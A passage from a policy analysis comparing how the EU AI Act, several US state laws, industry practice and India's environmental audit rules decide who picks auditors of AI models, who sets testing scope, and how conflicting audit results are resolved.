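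The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but the European Commission can also evaluate them itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Of these arrangements, this power comes closest to having someone other than the developer choose the laboratory and the extent of testing. The law firm Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois audits to the Digital Services Act, which follows the older model in which the largest online platforms pay for their own yearly audits.

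India has gone further with environmental audits. Rules issued by its Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of auditors nationwide, bar auditors with a financial interest in the company, and create a public auditor register. They leave fees to later guidelines. But they list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company) among an auditor's tasks, so it is unclear how much choice of auditor companies still have.

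| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who sets the extent of testing | Rule for conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' current practice (Frontier Model Forum) | Developer | Developer | None found |
| Proposals by Brundage and colleagues | Company, under terms that prevent shopping | Auditor can adjust the scope | None found |
| Illinois | Developer | The law and the developer's own framework | None found |
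| New York | Developer, if it uses one | Developer | None found |
| California | Developer, if it uses one; state agency to act on selection by 2028 | Standards still to come | None found |
| EU AI Act | Developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations | Developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations | None found |
| India's environmental audits | Random assignment | Government rules and guidelines | The official's report prevails |

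India's rule for conflicting results ranks the reports instead of weighting them. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report is final. This may be reasonable when both have measured the same chimney. In an AI audit, it would let a government institute that found no failures in 20 prompts overrule laboratories A, B and C, which found 166 failures in 3,000.
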